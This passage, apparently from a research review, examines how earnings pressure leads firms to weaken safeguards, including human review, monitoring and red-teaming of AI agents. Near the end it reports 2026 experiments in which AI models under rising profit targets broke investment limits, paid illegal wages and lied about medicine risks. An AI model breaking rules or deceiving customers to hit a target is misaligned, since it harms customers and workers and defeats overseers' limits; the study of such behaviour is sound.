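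Other studies suggest that investors notice too late. In *The Theory and Practice of Myopic Management*, Mizik (2010) identified companies that reported unusually high profits while spending unusually little on marketing and research. Their shares did poorly in later years, which suggests that investors had not allowed for the damage at the start. Tong and Zhang report that Bhojraj and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern, in which share prices rose when companies beat forecasts in ways that suggested myopia, and the penalty came only later.

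The studies disagree partly about which firms to count as myopic. Bhojraj and colleagues combined research, advertising and accounting choices in one measure, and Mizik also included marketing. Tong and Zhang looked only at research cuts, which are easier to spot because companies report research spending separately. Investors may therefore punish the cuts they can see and miss those hidden in general expenses, where most spending on AI safeguards would fall.

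Even a prompt penalty may not deter managers, because they can gain from a cut that shareholders dislike. Tong and Zhang found that chief executives who cut research and matched the previous year's profit received larger annual bonuses and higher total pay than those who did not cut and fell short. This finding is hard to reconcile with surveyed executives' claim that bonuses matter little.

### Is the damage large?

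Some scholars doubt that short-termism does much harm to the economy as a whole. Kaplan (2018), in *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, points out that critics have warned about it since at least the early 1980s. If companies had been sacrificing their future for that long, their profits should have suffered by now, but US corporate profits have been high. Investors have also paid for distant returns, for example by funding start-ups that lose money for years. Roe (2018), in *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact*, adds that research spending across the US economy has risen, and that investment in buildings and equipment is also weak in countries that depend less on stock markets.

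These are good arguments against the idea that earnings pressure has crippled American business, but weaker evidence against smaller effects. The slowdown that Terry estimates, about a quarter of a percent of output over five years, would be almost impossible to see in national statistics, and research spending could still rise strongly.

Some cuts may also do no lasting harm. According to Tong and Zhang, Gunny found in 2010 that companies that changed their operations to reach a target could later perform better. Their managers may have known that performance would improve, as in the signalling theory of Aghamolla and colleagues.

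### Is the pressure annual or quarterly?

Terry, Roychowdhury, and Tong and Zhang all studied annual profits. Gerakos and colleagues tested annual and quarterly targets the same way and found signs of real earnings management only in the annual data.

The method relies on what happens after the target period. If a company raises profit by lowering its estimate of unpaid bills by $10, it has to recognize the $10 later, when customers fail to pay, through an accounting entry that reduces profit. If it cuts advertising by $10 instead, it loses later sales ($15 in one illustration), and the loss shows up in cash. So if a company's profits fade unusually fast after it reaches a target, the split between cash and accounting entries indicates how it reached the target.

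The annual test compared suspect companies, whose profit had risen slightly without any growth in sales, with companies that had similarly small rises in profit but growing sales. For each extra dollar of profit this year, the change in profit the next year was 14 cents lower among the suspects than in the comparison group. About 8 cents of this gap was in cash and 6 cents in accounting entries, which is consistent with a mixture of real cuts and accounting adjustments. The mixture is unclear because the paper gives the share of real cuts as 35% in one place and 70% in another. Companies with stagnant sales may also have less durable profits for reasons unrelated to earnings management.

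For the quarterly test, Gerakos and colleagues compared companies that met the consensus for the fourth quarter, or beat it by a cent, with companies that missed by one or two cents. The first group's profits again faded faster, by about 9 cents per dollar, but this time the whole gap was in accounting entries, with no detectable gap in cash. The researchers find this plausible because managers have little time to change operations in the last weeks of a quarter.

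This counts against the simplest version of the quarterly claim, in which managers routinely push spending from one quarter into the next. If the retailer postponed $1 million of training until January, its January cash flow would be lower, and the test should detect this if enough companies did the same. The test is less informative about spending whose benefits come later. Gerakos and colleagues followed companies for only one quarter after the target, and their model assumes that a real cut reduces sales in the next period. A cut to research would rarely do that, nor would a cut to red-teaming an AI agent, unless the agent failed within three months.

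Other quarterly studies did find real cuts. Almeida and colleagues found that companies cut investment and employment after buying back shares to meet quarterly forecasts. The research cuts that Aghamolla and colleagues found after the fund scandal also helped companies reach the consensus forecast. Both results come from special circumstances, so they show that quarterly pressure can lead to real cuts but not that it commonly does.

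There is therefore stronger evidence for the effects of earnings pressure in general than for those of quarterly targets. Estimates from annual data, such as Terry's 4.4 points, do not measure the effect of a quarterly target. An annual target also gives managers more time to act. A manager with two weeks left in the quarter can postpone a training course or revise an estimate, while one drawing up the annual budget can decide not to hire the people who would test and supervise an AI agent.

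## Does earnings pressure reduce safety as well as research?

Earnings pressure probably reduces safety. Companies that just meet profit forecasts have more workplace injuries and release more toxic chemicals than other companies, and researchers have found similar patterns in product recalls, online tracking and data breaches. Most of these studies use the just-meet comparison, whose main weakness is that companies partly choose which side of a target they land on. Other evidence suggests that attention from analysts makes workplaces safer, even though analysts publish the forecasts that create the pressure.

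### Injuries at work

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, matched companies' profits with injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, the data covered 868 companies from 2002 to 2011 and included more than 35,000 workplace-years (one factory, warehouse or other site in one year). The researchers compared companies that met analysts' consensus earnings forecast, or beat it by no more than two cents a share, with companies that missed it or beat it by more.

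The median workplace of a company that just met the forecast had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 elsewhere. After controlling for other differences, the gap was between 5% and 15%. Caskey and Ozel put it at roughly 12% in their summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

Companies that comfortably beat the forecast had fewer injuries than those that just met it. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that strong demand may raise both earnings and injuries by making factories busier, because then the companies that comfortably beat the forecast should have had the most injuries.

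Caskey and Ozel found signs that both heavier workloads and lower spending contributed to injuries. At companies that just met the forecast, a 10% rise in output per employee went with about 1% more injuries, relative to other companies. Employees may have been working faster, or longer with less rest. Injuries also rose when discretionary spending fell unusually far, as one would expect if companies were cutting training and supervision. The evidence on spending is indirect because companies do not report safety spending, so the researchers used total discretionary spending instead.

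Caskey and Ozel suggest that people lose sight of safety because an approaching target feels more urgent than a remote chance of an accident. Managers may not have decided that more injuries were acceptable. The company's costs from injuries are also indirect and delayed, such as the higher pay it may later have to offer to attract workers.

UCLA Anderson Review describes the pressure as quarterly, but OSHA's figures are annual totals for each site, so they cannot show whether injuries rose in the last weeks of a company's fiscal quarter.

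The link between narrowly meeting earnings forecasts and injuries was weaker in heavily unionized industries, where unions negotiate safety rules and help enforce them. Among companies that narrowly met the forecast, injury rates were more than 6% lower at workplaces with a large union presence. The link was also weaker at companies that sell a lot to governments, which often restrict bids from firms with poor safety records.

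The third setting is workers' compensation insurance, which pays employees who are hurt at work. UCLA Anderson Review reports that injury rates were 4.8% lower in states with high premiums. The abstract of Caskey and Ozel's paper gives a more specific finding, that the link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker where premiums were more sensitive to injury claims. The distinction matters to anyone considering insurance as a remedy, because a high premium gives a company no reason to prevent injuries unless it depends on the company's own record.

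These differences are large compared with a gap of about 12%. But unionized companies and government suppliers differ from others in many ways, so introducing a union or changing an insurance rule might have a smaller effect.

Studies of other kinds of financial pressure also find effects on workers. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Qian and colleagues found in 2023 that injury rates were 10% higher at companies under attack from short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. The same article reports that safety improved in the two years after private equity firms bought public companies and took them off the stock market. These companies no longer had to meet analysts' forecasts, but their new owners also wanted clean safety records for when they sold the companies, so lower earnings pressure may not be the whole explanation.

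### Toxic releases

A company can also save money quickly by cleaning up less of its pollution. A factory can switch off the scrubber that removes toxic gas from its exhaust, save the running costs and switch it back on later. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 article in the *Review of Accounting Studies* which found that US companies released about 15% more toxic chemicals in years when they met the consensus earnings forecast or beat it by up to two cents than they did in their other years. The data came from reports that 559 companies filed with the US Environmental Protection Agency between 1994 and 2018.

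Extra output does not seem to explain the increase. Production was not unusually high in the years when companies just met the forecast, and releases did not rise when companies beat it comfortably.

The increase depended on how closely regulators were watching. Government monitoring stations measure lead and ozone in the air hourly or daily, and the researchers found no detectable rise in releases of either. Releases of the other chemicals rose, and regulators learn about those mainly from reports that companies file by June of the following year. This is some of the best evidence that visibility matters, because the comparison is between chemicals rather than between kinds of company.

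Companies with high environmental ratings polluted less overall, but their releases rose more than other companies' when they narrowly met the earnings forecast. The researchers suggest that a good record makes regulators and the public more lenient, so an occasional increase does the company less harm.

The main weakness is that companies report these figures themselves, once a year. The figures do not show when in the year the releases rose, or whether a manager had ordered the factory to save money.

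### Product recalls

*Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that companies that appeared to have changed their operations to meet an earnings target were more likely to recall products, and recalled them more often. Lower quality also harmed the companies' later performance, so at least some of the cuts in quality were probably short-sighted and did not just shift costs onto customers.

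The pattern was weaker where customers had more power over the company, presumably because a large buyer can inspect the goods or go elsewhere. It was also weaker at companies with more opportunities to grow, which fits Stein's prediction that mature companies are more prone to myopia.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of quality, because companies can partly control when they announce them. *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing* (Xie, 2021) presents evidence that carmakers time safety recalls according to when their debts fall due. Cause and effect may also be reversed, because a defective product can reduce profit and so give managers a reason to manage earnings, even if no earlier target had led them to lower quality. In *Damage Control*, Jiang, Magnan and colleagues (2018) studied earnings management by companies that were already facing a product-harm crisis.

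### More trackers on company websites

A third-party tracker is code on a website that records what visitors do and sends the information to another company, such as an advertising network. Adding trackers is a quick way to raise revenue, not a spending cut, and it creates risks for other people. It therefore resembles launching an AI agent early more than cutting research does.

*Privacy Lost?* (Chang, 2025) examines the websites of listed companies from 2018 to 2022, with 2,401 observations that each cover one site in one year. The average page loaded 7.5 trackers. Chang compared each site with others in the same industry, year and category, such as news or shopping. When a company's annual profit had narrowly exceeded the previous year's, its sites had about 1.5 more trackers than expected, or 20% of the average.

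Chang also found that after California's consumer privacy law took effect in January 2020, the number of trackers on US sites fell by about 1.5 relative to Canadian sites. The rise Chang associates with earnings pressure is about as large as the fall that followed this major privacy law.

Extra tracking benefits a company quickly, while the costs come later, if at all. UCLA Anderson Review's *Companies at Risk of an Earnings Miss Allow More Third-Party Trackers* reports that site visits rose by about 15% in the month after a company used more tracking than usual. The costs can include fines, such as the $1.2 million fine California imposed on the cosmetics retailer Sephora for allegedly sharing customers' data through trackers while claiming not to sell it. Only about 19% of the companies that just beat the previous year's profit had fewer trackers a year later, so most did not treat the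 extra tracking as temporary.

The evidence is thin, however. Only about 1% of the observations, or roughly 30, involve a company that just beat the previous year's profit. When Chang used analysts' annual forecasts as the target, the effect was about half as large. With quarterly forecasts, Chang detected no effect, though this may be because the tracker counts come from July of each year and cannot capture changes late in the year.

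The effect was about three-quarters smaller at companies where a board committee oversaw privacy. It was smaller by a similar amount in industries where privacy is a material financial risk, but this result is hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about which industries those are. Its text includes internet media, which makes up a third of the sample, while its sample breakdown leaves out internet media and includes media and entertainment instead. Dividing about 30 cases into groups also leaves very few in each.

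### Data breaches

Cybersecurity is a closer parallel to AI safeguards because it consists largely of staff, software and testing, and its benefit is the absence of incidents. *The impact of managerial myopia on cybersecurity* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined US companies from 2005 to 2017. Data breaches were more likely at companies whose discretionary spending was unusually low. The link came largely from companies that appeared to have cut spending to reach a short-term earnings target.

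The link was stronger where share prices reacted more to profit, as Stein's model would predict. It was also stronger at companies with large market shares and at companies where few institutions owned large blocks of stock.

Chong's *Interim dollar gains, cybersecurity pains*, a Singapore Management University article about the study, lists software, recruitment and training among the things myopic managers underfund. But the researchers measured total discretionary spending, not cybersecurity budgets, and total spending can be low for many reasons. A company in financial trouble, for instance, might spend little on everything and also run old, insecure systems. Companies also differ in how quickly they discover breaches, so a company may have been breached in a year when it reported none.

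Other researchers study what companies do after a breach, such as whether they cut research to limit the damage to profit. Those studies cannot show that earnings pressure weakens security, because the breach comes first. Chen, Li and colleagues also found that companies tended to increase their discretionary spending after a competitor announced a breach, possibly because they had underestimated the risk until then.

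A company's owners bear some of the cost of a breach. Chong notes that Verizon reduced its offer for Yahoo by $350 million after Yahoo announced a breach that affected more than a billion accounts. The reduction was less than 35 cents an account and did not include the cost to users.

### Can the same analysts create pressure and improve safety?

*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang, 2018) found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts, the opposite of what one might expect if analysts' forecasts lead companies to neglect safety. Its data also came from OSHA records, covering 31,336 workplace-years from 2002 to 2011. Companies at the 75th percentile of analyst coverage had 1.27 fewer injuries per 100 full-time workers than those at the 25th percentile, a difference equal to 16.4% of the average rate.

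That figure comes from a version of the test that does not adjust for fixed differences between industries or workplaces. The largest estimate across all versions is about four times the smallest, but in every version more analysts are associated with fewer injuries.

Analysts might prefer to follow well-run companies, which have fewer accidents anyway. To address this, Bradley and colleagues studied 16 brokerage closures and mergers that caused companies to lose analysts for reasons unrelated to the companies' own business. Injury rates at the affected workplaces rose by 33.2% relative to similar workplaces whose companies had not lost an analyst in this way. The estimate ranges from 21% to 44% depending on how the researchers matched the two groups.

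Losing analysts, often just one, had an effect twice as large as the entire difference between lightly and heavily covered companies. That is surprisingly large, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

Bradley and colleagues also tested for pressure and monitoring together. Companies that just met the forecast had more injuries, as Caskey and Ozel had found, while companies with more analysts had fewer. Both findings can be true because analysts influence managers in more than one way. Their forecasts create targets that managers are afraid to miss, but analysts also put pressure on managers to improve safety when they ask about accidents or write about injury rates. In 2017, for example, an analyst at Morgan Stanley praised the manufacturer TE Connectivity for reducing its injury rate from 0.47 to 0.26 per 100 employees in four years.

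A few analysts are enough to produce a consensus forecast, so another analyst may add little to the pressure but still be one more person who might ask about an accident. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* provides some direct evidence that analysts monitor safety. Companies with more analysts were more likely to include safety in the chief executive's pay contract, and their managers were more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. The published version (2022) adds that analysts made more difference at companies with weak internal governance and in industries with few union members, where fewer other people were checking on managers.

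In a similar argument about pollution, *Analyst coverage and corporate environmental policies* says that analysts make misconduct easier to detect and increase its consequences for the company.

Supervision by managers can also either improve or reduce safety, because a visiting manager can check that a machine has its safety guard or tell the staff to work faster. According to UCLA Anderson Review, 2020 research by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that a company's sites normally have fewer workplace violations when managers can easily travel there from headquarters. But when managers are under pressure to meet earnings expectations, easier travel goes with more violations.

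Some of the evidence on analysts is unfavourable. Abdulsalam's *Do Financial Analysts Influence Employee Treatment?* also used brokerage mergers and found that companies treated their employees better after losing analysts. Employee treatment covers more than injuries, so both results could be correct. Bradley and colleagues also cite a 2013 paper by He and Tian, which found that analysts hinder innovation by pressing managers to meet short-term goals. Analysts may protect workers from harms that show up in injury statistics while encouraging cuts that are harder to see.

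### What the weakened safeguards have in common

The safeguards in these studies are very different, but weakening any of them benefits the company within the year, and other people bear much of the harm. The table also shows where the link with earnings pressure was weaker.

| Safeguard | Gain to the company this year | Who is harmed | Where the link was weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe working pace and training | More output, lower spending | Employees | Strong unions, claim-sensitive premiums, government customers |
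| Pollution control | Lower running costs | The public | Chemicals that regulators monitor continuously |
| Product quality | Lower costs | Customers | Powerful customers, more growth opportunities |
| Limits on web tracking | More visits and sales | Website visitors | A board committee that oversees privacy |
| Cybersecurity | Lower spending | People whose data leak | Large institutional shareholders |

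The harm can be immediate, as injuries and toxic releases were higher in the same year that the company barely met its forecast. The cost to the company comes later, through lawsuits, higher wages or lost customers, and sometimes it never comes. This delay affects managers' incentives, because a manager who expects the company to pay within the year gains little from cutting safety.

In most of the settings in the last column, someone could see the problem early or make the company pay for it. This suggests earnings pressure does the most damage where a safeguard protects outsiders who can do neither. The pattern is only suggestive, because the studies measured these conditions differently and researchers are more likely to publish a link than a failure to find one.

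The studies also cover only harms that leave a record, such as an injury log or a recall notice. Earnings pressure could have a larger effect on safeguards whose failures nobody records, possibly including some checks on AI agents, but the studies' methods would not detect it.

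## Which safeguards on an AI agent would be easiest to cut?

Standby staff, human review and repeated testing of a live agent would probably be the easiest safeguards to cut. Their costs reduce profit immediately, few outsiders would notice the cuts, and any harm might not appear until a later quarter, if at all. Testing before launch is somewhat protected from cuts because US accounting rules often let companies spread its cost over several years. This is an inference from accounting rules and how the safeguards work.

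### When each cost reaches profit

A company capitalizes some software costs, spreading them over several years as it does the cost of a building. It expenses others, deducting them at once, so cutting these raises this quarter's profit the most.

Current US accounting rules divide internal-use software projects into stages. Internal-use software includes software that customers can reach only over the internet, according to KPMG's *Software data costs*. Crowe's *How To Account for AI Spend Under U.S. GAAP* (2026), an accounting firm's guide, applies the stages to AI. Companies expense early trials of whether an AI platform can do the job, then capitalize much of the cost of connecting it to their own systems and testing it. After launch, they expense staff training, maintenance and routine retraining of the model. They usually expense the platform subscription throughout because they are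 paying for access to software they don't possess.

Deloitte's *Accounting for AI Costs Associated With Internal-Use Software Development* adds that a company cannot capitalize a shared AI subscription just by dividing the fee among its projects. If the retailer uses one tool both to test new agents and to watch live ones, it will probably have to expense the fee.

In *Accounting Standards Update 2025-06* (2025), the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting rules, changed the test for when capitalization begins. The update removes the stages for financial years beginning after December 15, 2027, though companies may adopt it sooner. A company will start capitalizing once managers have committed the money and the project is likely to be completed and used as intended. If the software has novel or unproven features, the company must first resolve the uncertainty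 about them through coding and testing. It must stop capitalizing when all substantial testing is complete. FASB acknowledges that capitalization may stop soon after it starts for novel hosted software, so that companies expense most of the cost.

The amendment could therefore make cutting tests of novel agents more tempting. Much depends on managers' judgment, and KPMG's *Accounting for internal-use software costs* (2025) notes that companies in similar circumstances may reach different conclusions about what is novel and how much testing is enough.

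No US accounting standard deals specifically with AI, so the last column of this table is an interpretation of the general rules.

| Safeguard | Main cost | When it reaches profit |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Reviewers' pay | At once |
| Monitoring | Software fees, staff who answer alarms | Mostly at once |
| Red-teaming before launch | Testers' pay, outside contractors | Over several years if it counts as development testing, otherwise at once |
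| Red-teaming after launch | The same | At once, unless it is part of adding new functions |
| Staged release | Savings that arrive later | At once, as lower profit |
| Logs | Storage | At once |
| Reversible actions | Engineers' time | Over several years if they build them before launch |
| Standby staff | Pay and training | At once |

### Human review

A company can cut review by sending fewer actions to reviewers or by employing fewer reviewers for the same number of actions. Cutting reviewers is harder to notice. If a retailer's ten clerks each check 200 refunds in an eight-hour day, they have 2.4 minutes for each one. With five clerks, each refund gets 1.2 minutes, but the retailer can still say that a person approves every refund. The clerks may already have been inattentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one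 request after another stop paying close attention.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known errors into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Without such a test, the reviewers may be the only people who know that the checks have weakened. Wrong refunds could begin within days but might look like ordinary losses for months.

Some cuts to review are sensible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the trade-off with a simple model, in which the expected cost per action is:

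*C* = (1 − *a*)*c* + *ah*(1 + *βa*)

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of one review, and *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action. The term *β* measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. When *h* is less than *c*, the cheapest level of autonomy is *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), or full autonomy if the formula gives more than 1.

Suppose a review costs $3, the expected harm is $1 and *β* is 1.28. The best policy is to review 22% of actions. Halving that to 11% saves 33 cents per action but adds about 35 cents of expected harm, so the company loses less than 2 cents per action. If the expected harm is really $2, the same cut adds 69 cents of harm and the company loses 36 cents. The saving is certain to arrive this quarter, while the harm may not, and a manager who does not know which harm figure is right can defend the cut in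 good faith.

Which actions people review can matter more than how many they review. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) replayed records of 2,158 agent runs to see when different rules would have required approval. In 29 runs, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action by the agent. A simple rule based on whether an action reads or changes data would have held 18 of those actions for approval. A rule based also on what the agent had read earlier would have held all 29, while requiring 1,904 approvals instead of 1,895 across 1,209 ordinary runs. All of the improvement came from treating web lookups as a possible way to leak data. A replay cannot show whether a person would have refused the actions.

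### Monitoring

The retailer could save money on monitoring by raising the threshold for an alarm or leaving nobody on duty at night. Customers and investors would not know about either change, though its engineers would.

Cutting monitoring also hides the effects of other cuts. If a fault makes the agent overpay customers by $500 an hour, an alarm within the first hour limits the loss to $500, but the loss reaches $84,000 if no one notices for a week. Meanwhile, the company records fewer incidents, so the cut can look like an improvement.

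Cutting the monitoring software may save little if the company is tied to a contract for it. The staff who answer its alarms are easier to cut, but without them no one reads the logs.

### Red-teaming

Red-teaming is easy to postpone because a delay looks like a change of schedule. The testers and the product team would notice, but outsiders would not unless a customer or insurer asked to see the results. The harm begins when someone finds a fault that testing could have caught, whether by accident or by looking for it. That could happen the day after launch or never.

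The temptation to cut testing depends on when the tests take place. Before launch, the testers' pay may not reduce this quarter's profit, so postponing the tests helps only if the retailer starts saving money with the agent sooner. After launch, the retailer may need to repeat the tests whenever the developer updates the model. These repeat tests are probably a current expense, like maintenance, and the agent keeps working without them.

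### Staged release

In a staged release, the company gives the agent a small share of the work and gradually increases it while watching for problems. The main cost is delayed savings. Suppose full use of the refund agent would save the retailer $1 million a quarter. If it handles 5% of cases in the first month, 25% in the second and all of them in the third, the retailer saves about $0.43 million in the first quarter. Skipping the stages would add another $0.57 million to that quarter's profit.

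A staged release is easy to cut because skipping it requires no budget cut, so there is nothing in the accounts for an auditor or investor to question. The resulting harm can be fast and widespread. If a fault affects one case in a thousand and a retailer handles 100,000 cases a month, releasing the agent to 5% of cases affects about five customers in the first month, while a full release affects about 100.

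Staged release may be harder to skip than it looks, because the product team, the customer-service managers and often the supplier know the launch plan. A fault that affects many customers in the first week is also easy to trace to the launch decision.

### Logs, reversible actions and standby staff

A log is cheap but cannot undo anything by itself. Waghmare and Sufi list three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: a full record of that state, the authority to put it back without anyone else's help, and an assurance that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A log may meet only the first. If a retailer's agent refunds the wrong customer, the retailer can see the payment but may need the customer's cooperation to recover it.

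Waghmare and Sufi also rated 536 software tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools outside the safest class, they put 115 in the least reversible class. The ratings are drafts made with AI assistance. When one of the researchers re-rated 148 tools, again with AI assistance, 75 ratings stayed the same and 67 of the other 73 changed to less reversible.

An agent's mistakes become harder to undo with time. In one experiment, restoring a saved copy of a file wiped out changes that a colleague had made after the agent's edit. A company that has cut monitoring will find mistakes later, when restoring a saved copy would erase more work.

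Engineers can build recovery into the agent. *POLAR* (2026) describes systems that prepare an opposing action for each step and, after a failure, run those actions in reverse order. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that an agent's tools determine how much of its task can be reversed, so a company can work this out before launch. Cutting this engineering adds little to the quarter's earnings if the company would have capitalized the cost, but it could still bring the launch forward.

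Standby staff are the most expensive safeguard, and cutting them is often the reason for buying the agent. Investors may well notice the layoffs but see them as a gain in efficiency. The harm appears only when the agent fails, which may be years later. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that managers mistake plausible AI output for a full replacement of human skill and lose the people they need for recovery. The argument is conceptual and offers no new data. One partial remedy in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* is to reserve some decisions for people, so that they keep their skills while doing useful work.

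### Two cents short

A hypothetical company has 100 million shares and expects to earn 98 cents a share this quarter. The analyst consensus is $1.00. To match the consensus, the company needs another $2 million after tax, or about $2.67 million before tax at a 25% rate. Its managers consider three cuts, shown here in millions of dollars before tax.

| Cut | Effect on this quarter's profit | Lasting saving |
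|---|---|---|
| Halve human review for the quarter | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Postpone red-teaming to next quarter | 1.20 | 0 |
| Release standby staff | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Total | 2.75 | 1.55 |

The cuts add $2.06 million after tax, which brings earnings to just over $1.00 a share. Companies report earnings per share to the nearest cent, so cuts of about $2 million before tax would have been enough.

Suppose the cuts raise the chance of a $150 million incident from 1% to 3% for the quarter. The company's expected loss rises by 2% of $150 million, or $3 million. That is slightly more than the $2.75 million the cuts add to profit. It is also almost twice the lasting saving, which is only $1.55 million because the company still has to pay for the red-teaming next quarter.

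The answer depends heavily on the assumed risk. The next table uses the lasting saving. Its last column also includes an assumed cost to outsiders of $150 million if an incident occurs. Amounts are in millions of dollars before tax.

| Rise in the chance of an incident | Added expected loss to the company | Net result for the company | Net result including outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percentage points | 0.75 | +0.80 | +0.05 |
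| 1 point | 1.50 | +0.05 | −1.45 |
| 2 points | 3.00 | −1.45 | −4.45 |
| 4 points | 6.00 | −4.45 | −10.45 |

If the risk rises by one percentage point, the cuts slightly benefit the company and harm society, and if it rises by two, they harm both. The managers can hardly learn from experience how much the risk has risen. At 1% a quarter, an incident happens on average once in 25 years, and at 3% about once in eight. Even at 3%, there is a 97% chance that the quarter passes without one. Red-teaming, which they have just postponed, might give them a better estimate.

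The plan also has to start early, because the savings on review and standby staff build up over the 13 weeks of the quarter. With two weeks left, they would come to only about $0.24 million, which together with the postponed red-teaming would leave the company at 99 cents. It would also end up at 99 cents if it would otherwise have capitalized the red-teaming, since postponing it would then add almost nothing to this quarter's profit. This fits the finding by Gerakos and colleagues that real cuts show up in annual data but are hard to detect around quarterly targets.

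Severance pay could also spoil the plan, depending on which profit figure investors follow. Many US companies also report adjusted earnings, which leave out costs they consider unusual, often including severance, and analysts often forecast this figure. If the standby staff received $1 million in severance, official earnings would be 99 cents a share, but adjusted earnings would still be $1.00. The company has to show how the two figures differ, so a careful reader can find the charge. If it later has to rehire, the cost of hiring and training a new team will normally count as an ordinary expense.

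### Sell first, fix later

Releasing an imperfect product early can be good business even without earnings pressure. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a software company that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on fixing it afterwards. Once the company has written a patch, sending it to every customer costs almost nothing extra. The larger the market, the less the patch costs per customer, so it pays to release early and fix the faults later.

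Suppose releasing software early brings in an extra $1 million, and a fault costs $0.2 million to fix before release or $0.5 million afterwards. Releasing early leaves the seller $0.7 million better off, whether it has sold a thousand copies or a million. A kettle maker with the same $1 million gain should have waited if it sold 100,000 faulty kettles that cost $15 each to repair, because the repairs would come to $1.5 million.

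Early release can be good for customers as well. The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* shows that a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. As with research, the seller probably cannot charge for everything customers gain. The 2003 paper adds competition between two companies. The one whose product offers more value releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but it spends more on patches.

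Many AI agents run on the supplier's computers, which makes them even easier to patch. *Patching the Cloud* models this kind of software, where the supplier bears more of the cost of defects than it would if customers ran the software themselves. The supplier still does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller share of them. Making a supplier pay more for defects may therefore not be enough to delay a release.

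This logic is weaker for an agent that acts, because a patch changes only its future actions. Suppose the faulty refund agent has already paid 40,000 customers by mistake, and recovering each payment takes $30 of staff time. The clean-up costs $1.2 million on top of the $0.5 million patch, so launching early leaves the retailer $0.5 million worse off than waiting. Like the kettle maker's repair bill, the clean-up cost grows with the number of faults that have reached customers. Some customers will refuse to return the money, and no spending can undo the disclosure if the agent has emailed private data to a stranger.

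*The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* finds that patches can benefit society when they are cheap for the supplier to develop or for customers to install. An agent meets this condition only if its mistakes are cheap to reverse. If the retailer held each refund for a day before paying, it could cancel most of the wrong ones, and an early launch might make sense again. Cutting rollback capacity to launch sooner therefore removes the justification for launching early.

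### Pressure to delay an agent

Earnings pressure can also delay an agent, because the costs start before the savings. Some executives interviewed by Graham and colleagues postponed software spending under similar pressure. Crowe reports that multiyear AI platform agreements commonly cost $1 million or more a year. The accounting firm EY counts governance, organizational change and recovery from failures among the other costs of agents. PYMNTS's *Businesses Adapt AI Budgets to Match Usage-Based Pricing* roughly estimates that for every dollar companies spend on AI models, they spend $5 to $10 preparing the models for use and monitoring them.

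Suppose an agent adds $1.5 million of current expenses for fees, staff training and data cleaning in its first quarter, then saves $1 million in each later quarter. For the company that was two cents short, starting now would widen the gap to about three cents, which would give its managers a reason to wait.

The direction of the pressure therefore depends on how far the project has got. A company at risk of missing its target has reason to delay the project before paying for the set-up, but to hurry once it has paid and only testing or a staged release stands between it and the savings. Even then, it has a small accounting reason to wait, because launching the agent ends capitalization and the company starts to deduct the costs it had spread over later years.

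### When the target reaches the agent's instructions

A profit target could also weaken safety even if no one cuts spending. If managers raise a sales or cost target and someone copies it into the agent's instructions, the agent may break rules to reach it. Two experiments from 2026 suggest this can happen.

In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) put eight AI models in charge of simulated business decisions for 30 periods, with a target that became harder every ten periods. In one task, the models managed investments and had to keep each holding below a limit. All eight obeyed the limit during the first ten periods. When the target rose beyond what they could earn within the limit, they broke it in 87.5% of decisions on average. In a control version where the target stayed at its starting level, none ever broke the limit.

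In another task, the agent had to set wages. In the last ten periods, the cost target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320 yuan. Five of the eight models paid illegal wages at least some of the time. Ling and colleagues compare the sudden jumps in the target to the way companies reset quarterly or annual goals.

Testing could also give false comfort. In one-off investment decisions, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the rules only 0.3% of the time. In the 30-period version, both broke the limit in at least 90% of decisions once the target became unreachable. A red team that tested the agent only against this quarter's target could miss how it would behave under next quarter's.

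In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested eight models as sales assistants in simulated conversations. The instructions ranged from neutral to a statement that only revenue mattered. Under the most extreme instructions, six models failed severely in 17% to 41% of scenarios, for example by lying about the risks of a medicine. GPT-5.2 failed severely in 2% and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Most models were no more careful when the possible harm was greater.

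Under the extreme instructions, the assistant had to leave out warnings that might put off a buyer, so the test partly measured obedience to a bad instruction. Claude Opus 4.5 also served as the judge, although the researchers compared its scores with those of other models and people and found negligible bias in its own favour. The investment and wage experiment is closer to ordinary business pressure, because nobody told the agents to break a rule. But its targets were impossible to meet lawfully, unlike most company targets, and newer models may behave differently. Neither experiment shows how often companies write their own earnings goals into an agent's instructions. Doing so would take minutes, cost nothing and leave no trace in the accounts.

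## Is there evidence that companies deploy agents too early for financial reasons?

There is little direct evidence. No published study appears to have tested whether companies at risk of missing a profit target launch AI agents earlier, or with weaker safeguards, than other companies. Many executives say they feel pressure to show returns from agents quickly, and some well-known companies have replaced staff with AI and then changed course. But a company can press for returns without being at risk of missing a profit target, and nobody seems to have documented that such a target caused any of the best-known reversals.

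### What researchers have not measured

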